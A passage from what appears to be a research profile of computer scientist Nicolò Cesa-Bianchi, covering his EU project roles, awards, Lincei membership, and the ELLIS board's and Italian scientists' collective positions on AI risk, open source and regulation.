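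- **Privacy:** how to learn from data without exposing the people it describes
- **Human agency and oversight:** how people can stay in control of what a system does

The project was due to end in August 2025, but the European Commission extended it by a year. By spring 2026 its researchers had published more than 200 open-access papers, according to *ELSA*, a 2026 presentation by Plamen Angelov of Lancaster University, who led one of the project's work packages. The project had also produced software and a benchmarking platform, and its doctoral programme had drawn more than 300 applications.

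No document ties the Milan group to a particular part of ELSA. Cesa-Bianchi's work on algorithms that face a hostile opponent would fit the robustness part, but this is a guess based on the subject matter. His role in the project shows that his group took part in AI safety research, but it isn't evidence of his personal view of AI risk.

ELIAS, the European Lighthouse of AI for Sustainability, runs from 2023 to 2027. The Milan group's research in it is also undocumented, apart from the workshop with RIKEN AIP.

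### Which posts he still holds

The CV lists many posts without end dates, but it is more than three years old. Cesa-Bianchi's home page listed fewer posts in July 2026, and the end dates of the projects show whether he still holds some of the others.

| Post | Status in December 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| ELLIS board member | Current | Elected in 2025 for two years |
| ELLIS fellow and co-director of the Milan unit | Current | Home page, July 2026 |
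| Co-director of an ELLIS programme | Probably current | ELLIS profile, June 2026 |
| Associate editor of *TheoretiCS* | Probably current | Home page, July 2026 |
| Local lead in ELIAS | Probably current | Project runs until 2027 |
| Local lead in ELSA | Ended | Project ended in August 2026 |
| Co-coordinator of FAIR Spoke 4 | Probably ended | Project ended in December 2025 |
| CINI laboratory and national doctorate committees | Unclear | Open-ended in the 2023 CV, absent from the home page |
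| Finnish advisory board and ETH Zurich panel | Unclear | Open-ended in the 2023 CV, absent from the home page |

His Lincei profile still mentions the CINI committee, but the profile is undated. His home page is brief, so he may have left some roles out.

### Company awards

Five awards from technology companies appear in the CV:

| Years | Award |
|---|---|
| 2010 | Google Research Award |
| 2011–2014 | Xerox University Affairs Committee Award |
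| 2017 | Criteo Faculty Award |
| 2018–2021 | Google Faculty Award |
| 2021 | IBM Academic Award |

Companies use awards of this type to fund university research they think is worth paying for, not to reward past achievements as a medal does. The CV lists them with his EU and ministry grants. The amounts are undocumented. Criteo's interest is easy to understand because it is an online advertising company, and choosing which advertisement to show is a standard use of bandit algorithms.

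The Lincei profile calls the second Google grant a "Focused" award. This may be the right name, because Google used it for larger grants lasting several years, while its faculty awards normally covered one year.

### Election to the Accademia dei Lincei

The Accademia dei Lincei, Italy's national academy, elected Cesa-Bianchi a corresponding member in 2023. The academy was founded in Rome in 1603, and Galileo was one of its first members. Unlike the company awards, election honours a scholar's work as a whole. The academy's list, *Nuovi Soci Lincei 2023* (2023), puts him in the section for mechanics and applications of mathematics, next to the mathematician Franco Flandoli. The list has no category for computer science.

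By June 2026 his page on the academy's site listed him under computer science, with the rank of "Nazionale". The change of category seems to come from a reorganisation. In 2025 the academy elected Stefano Leonardi, one of his co-authors on bilateral trade, to a new computer science category. Earlier members have also moved, including the cryptographer Silvio Micali, a member since 2017, who now appears under engineering, another new category.

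The change of rank is harder to explain without a promotion. National members rank above corresponding members, and the site does not use "Nazionale" for every Italian, since it lists Leonardi and Micali as "Corrispondente". The site's English version labels this field "Present Membership Type", so it should show a member's current rank.

His page still gives 2023 as the year of his election, but this is not evidence against a promotion, because the academy's online list of members still gives 2011 as the election year of the chemist Marta Catellani, who appears among the new national members in its *Newsletter n. 54* (2024).

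So the academy very probably promoted him, most likely in the 2025 elections. He is not on the October 2024 list of new members and promotions, so any promotion came between then and June 2026. No announcement of it is known, and his page could be wrong. No other honour since 2023 is documented.

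## What has he said in public about AI research and its risks?

Cesa-Bianchi has few documented remarks on AI policy, and the most detailed are from 2018. Most of the public positions linked to him are collective statements from ELLIS, whose board he joined in 2022, and they don't show how far he agreed with each line.

### His own words

The Italian IT trade publication LineaEDP quoted Cesa-Bianchi when the ELLIS network launched in December 2018. He said the network aimed to revive European AI research, which he placed behind that of the United States, Canada and China, and to emphasize the safety and ethics of AI applications.

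He also worried that companies were hiring away Europe's best researchers, though he said the companies, too, knew that research was essential. He wanted to reach a balance with industry by investing in researchers and creating ELLIS fellows at European universities and institutes. ELLIS also planned to promote joint work between universities and industry on commercial uses of AI.

This is his only known personal remark on AI safety, and he did not name the dangers he had in mind. He could have meant a self-driving car that misreads a road sign, or a medical system that works badly for some patients. We can't tell from the remark how he rates the risk of an AI system escaping human control.

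In February 2026 ELLIS asked him some quick questions on camera for its series on board members. They included these three:

- Does the field need more data or better algorithms?
- Is it better to build a system end to end, with one model that goes from raw input to final answer, or from modules that each do part of the job?
- Does progress depend on breakthroughs or on steady scaling, meaning bigger models with more data and computing power?

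His answers are on video, and no transcript is known. Several of his theorems show that no algorithm can learn faster than a certain rate, and that once an algorithm reaches that rate, only more data helps. So we can't assume he would choose better algorithms just because he designs them.

He has appeared at other public events on AI, but what he said there is undocumented. In February 2024 he was due to lecture online to secondary schools. The poster, the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei's *Macchine che apprendono* (2024), mentions the benefits and risks of AI in daily life, but the organisers wrote that description. The programme of a conference in Rome a year later, Gruppo 2003's *L'Intelligenza artificiale e il futuro della ricerca* (2025), lists him as one of three presenters of a session on how AI affects research. An undated CNR document lists him among the Italian speakers at a meeting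 with Chinese researchers, which ended with a discussion of trustworthy AI, ethics and the need for basic research.

Quotidiano di Ragusa's article on the launch of the Milan unit, *Quattro università milanesi insieme per l'intelligenza artificiale* (2021), quotes a leader from each of the four universities but does not quote Cesa-Bianchi.

### Collective: the ELLIS board on the risks of AI

On 12 June 2023, the ELLIS board gave its view of AI's risks to society in its *Board Statement*. It signed as "The ELLIS Board", without individual names, and said it did not claim to speak for all of ELLIS. Cesa-Bianchi was on the board by then, but his part in drafting or approving the text is undocumented.

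Board members made the same case at greater length in The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers. They identified themselves only as members of the ELLIS board, so it is unclear whether he helped write the article.

They began by dividing AI into three levels. Narrow AI performs specific tasks, general AI would match human intelligence across a wide range of tasks, and super AI would surpass people at everything. They put every existing system, including ChatGPT, in the narrow class. They wrote that general AI was largely hypothetical and super AI even more speculative.

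But existing systems were already doing harm, and the board members listed ten problems that should come first. The systems manipulate opinion, discriminate, produce falsehoods, and make mistakes or get tricked. The companies that build them take data without consent or payment, pay workers badly to label it, and have a large carbon footprint. The other problems are a lack of transparency, lost jobs, and the concentration of power in a few companies.

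The board members argued that society has to set priorities because nobody can predict the future and effort is limited. They compared the "remote possibility" of an uncontrolled superintelligence with the 3.6 billion people who are highly vulnerable to climate change, the 2 billion affected by conflict and the roughly 1 billion living on less than a dollar a day. Super AI had caused none of these problems. They said talk of extinction distracted from documented harms and spread needless panic, which particularly concerned them because governments were considering new rules with advice from technology companies.

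In its statement, the board conceded that nobody can guarantee that a catastrophe is impossible. It said it aimed to balance a public debate dominated by fear of catastrophe.

The argument depends on the risk being remote, but the board members gave no probability. Their main reason for thinking it remote was that nobody had built such a system. Even a small chance of human extinction could outweigh a certain but limited harm. Biased hiring software did not cause poverty or war either, so the board's comparison with them would also push most of its own ten priorities down the list.

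The point about attention is stronger, because legislators have limited time and a company may be more comfortable discussing rules for future systems than for the ones it sells today. But the board offered no evidence that fear of extinction had displaced work on present harms. Some of that work would help with both, since a model that nobody can inspect, or that an attacker can easily trick, is a problem whether the danger is discrimination or loss of control.

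### The extinction statement and what followed

The board was responding to "recent open letters" that it did not name. Thirteen days earlier, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed, as did Andrew Barto, co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning.

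The two groups disagreed less than their headlines suggest, since the Center for AI Safety also called it crucial to address the harm AI was already doing. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, argued that the public had not been thinking about pandemics before COVID-19, and that it was not too early to prepare for the dangers of more advanced AI. He thought society could deal with present and future risks together, while the ELLIS board thought future risks were coming to dominate the discussion.

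Since then, the debate has moved from whether to take the danger seriously towards what to do about it. The 2023 sentence included no specific policy proposal. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems help to build their successors.

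Calling a risk hypothetical is harder when so many people who work on the technology want a way to control how fast it develops. The board members' three levels are also less convincing now. Calling ChatGPT narrow was already hard to justify in 2023, because the same system could write essays, translate and program. But their worry about concentrated power still applies, and a badly designed agreement on pace could protect the leading companies from newcomers. Cesa-Bianchi's view of the letter is undocumented.

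### Collective: rules for AI models

In an open letter dated 26 November 2023, *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, Italian scientists asked their government to support binding rules for large generative models. The European Union was then negotiating the final text of its AI Act.

Its main argument is that companies that develop AI models should share responsibility for the tools built on them. Suppose a small Italian firm sells a tool for doctors that runs on a large American company's model. If the law covers only the finished tool, the small firm has to guarantee that it is robust and transparent without having any control over the model. Rules for the model's developer would put part of that responsibility on the company that can fix problems in the model. The scientists therefore saw regulation as protecting European industry rather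 than holding it back. They rejected voluntary codes of conduct as insufficient because nobody can impose a penalty for breaking them.

The scientists mostly described present defects, such as bias, unpredictable errors and the ease of producing disinformation. They also mentioned "existential risks" to democracy, science and work, using the term to cover more than human extinction. Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, signed both this letter and the extinction statement, so at least these two supported rules on existing systems while also being concerned about future ones.

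Cesa-Bianchi's name is not on the list of signatories. The CINI AI laboratory and the FAIR foundation, where he had roles, signed as institutions. Nicola Gatti and Gabriella Pasi, his fellow coordinators in the Milan ELLIS unit, signed as individuals. Neither his absence from the list nor the institutions' signatures show whether he agreed with the letter. He may never have seen it, or may have thought the institutions' signatures were enough.

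ELLIS put more emphasis on avoiding rules that would hurt open-source AI, meaning models and software that anyone can download and modify. It supported two open letters to the European Parliament from LAION, a non-profit that makes large datasets and models publicly available. One warned that the draft AI Act could stifle open-source research, and the other asked for fewer regulatory hurdles and for incentives to release models openly.

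This is compatible with the Italian letter as long as the strict rules fall on large commercial developers. Satisfying both is harder when a large company releases a powerful model openly. A small firm that builds on the model still needs to know how the company trained and tested it, but strict duties might discourage the company from releasing it.

In a policy roadmap of 30 June 2023, ELLIS (2023) argued that openness makes AI safer because independent researchers can find weaknesses quickly. It accepted that openness can also make misuse easier, but said the benefits had historically outweighed the risks. That history may be a poor guide to powerful models, because nobody can recall a model from everyone who has downloaded it, whereas the maker of an ordinary program can send out a fix for a flaw.

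### Collective: computers and researchers for Europe

In the roadmap, ELLIS mainly called for public computing power. It argued that AI models keep improving with more data and computation, and estimated that operating a supercomputer that runs GPT-4 costs well over €1 billion. Few organisations could pay that, and Europe had none of the large AI companies. ELLIS therefore wanted European governments to set up a research organisation with institutions across the continent and enough computing power to train the next generation of models.

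The chips training a large model must exchange data constantly and very fast, so distant cities could not share the work. Europe would need at least one very large computing centre, ideally somewhere with affordable, sustainable energy and easy cooling. Researchers could use it from elsewhere. ELLIS noted that many AI researchers already don't know where their algorithms run.

It opposed gathering the researchers at a single site. It predicted that one country would most likely absorb much of the EU's future funding without attracting the talent to match. Researchers at Europe's best existing centres might then leave for other continents. A single institute could also lose touch with the industries and communities it was meant to benefit.

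ELLIS had an interest in this conclusion, because it was already a network of 39 units and was offering its own structures as a basis for the new organisation. It gave no evidence for its prediction about talent. People working on the same model at a single site can also meet every day, an advantage the roadmap does not mention.

In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI. It included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", computing centres with 100,000 advanced chips. ELLIS (2025) welcomed the money as long overdue but warned that computers would not reach their potential without skilled people to use them. It cited the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, and credited its success to teams built around talent.

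In 2018, Cesa-Bianchi said that Europe was losing its best researchers to industry. ELLIS returned to this problem in its 2025 text, which emphasized people. No documentation shows whether he influenced that text.

ELLIS also proposed that, with significant European funding, it could become an AI equivalent of CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, or EMBL, the European Molecular Biology Laboratory. EMBL is the better match for the 2023 roadmap because it has sites in several countries, while CERN's main facilities are in one place.
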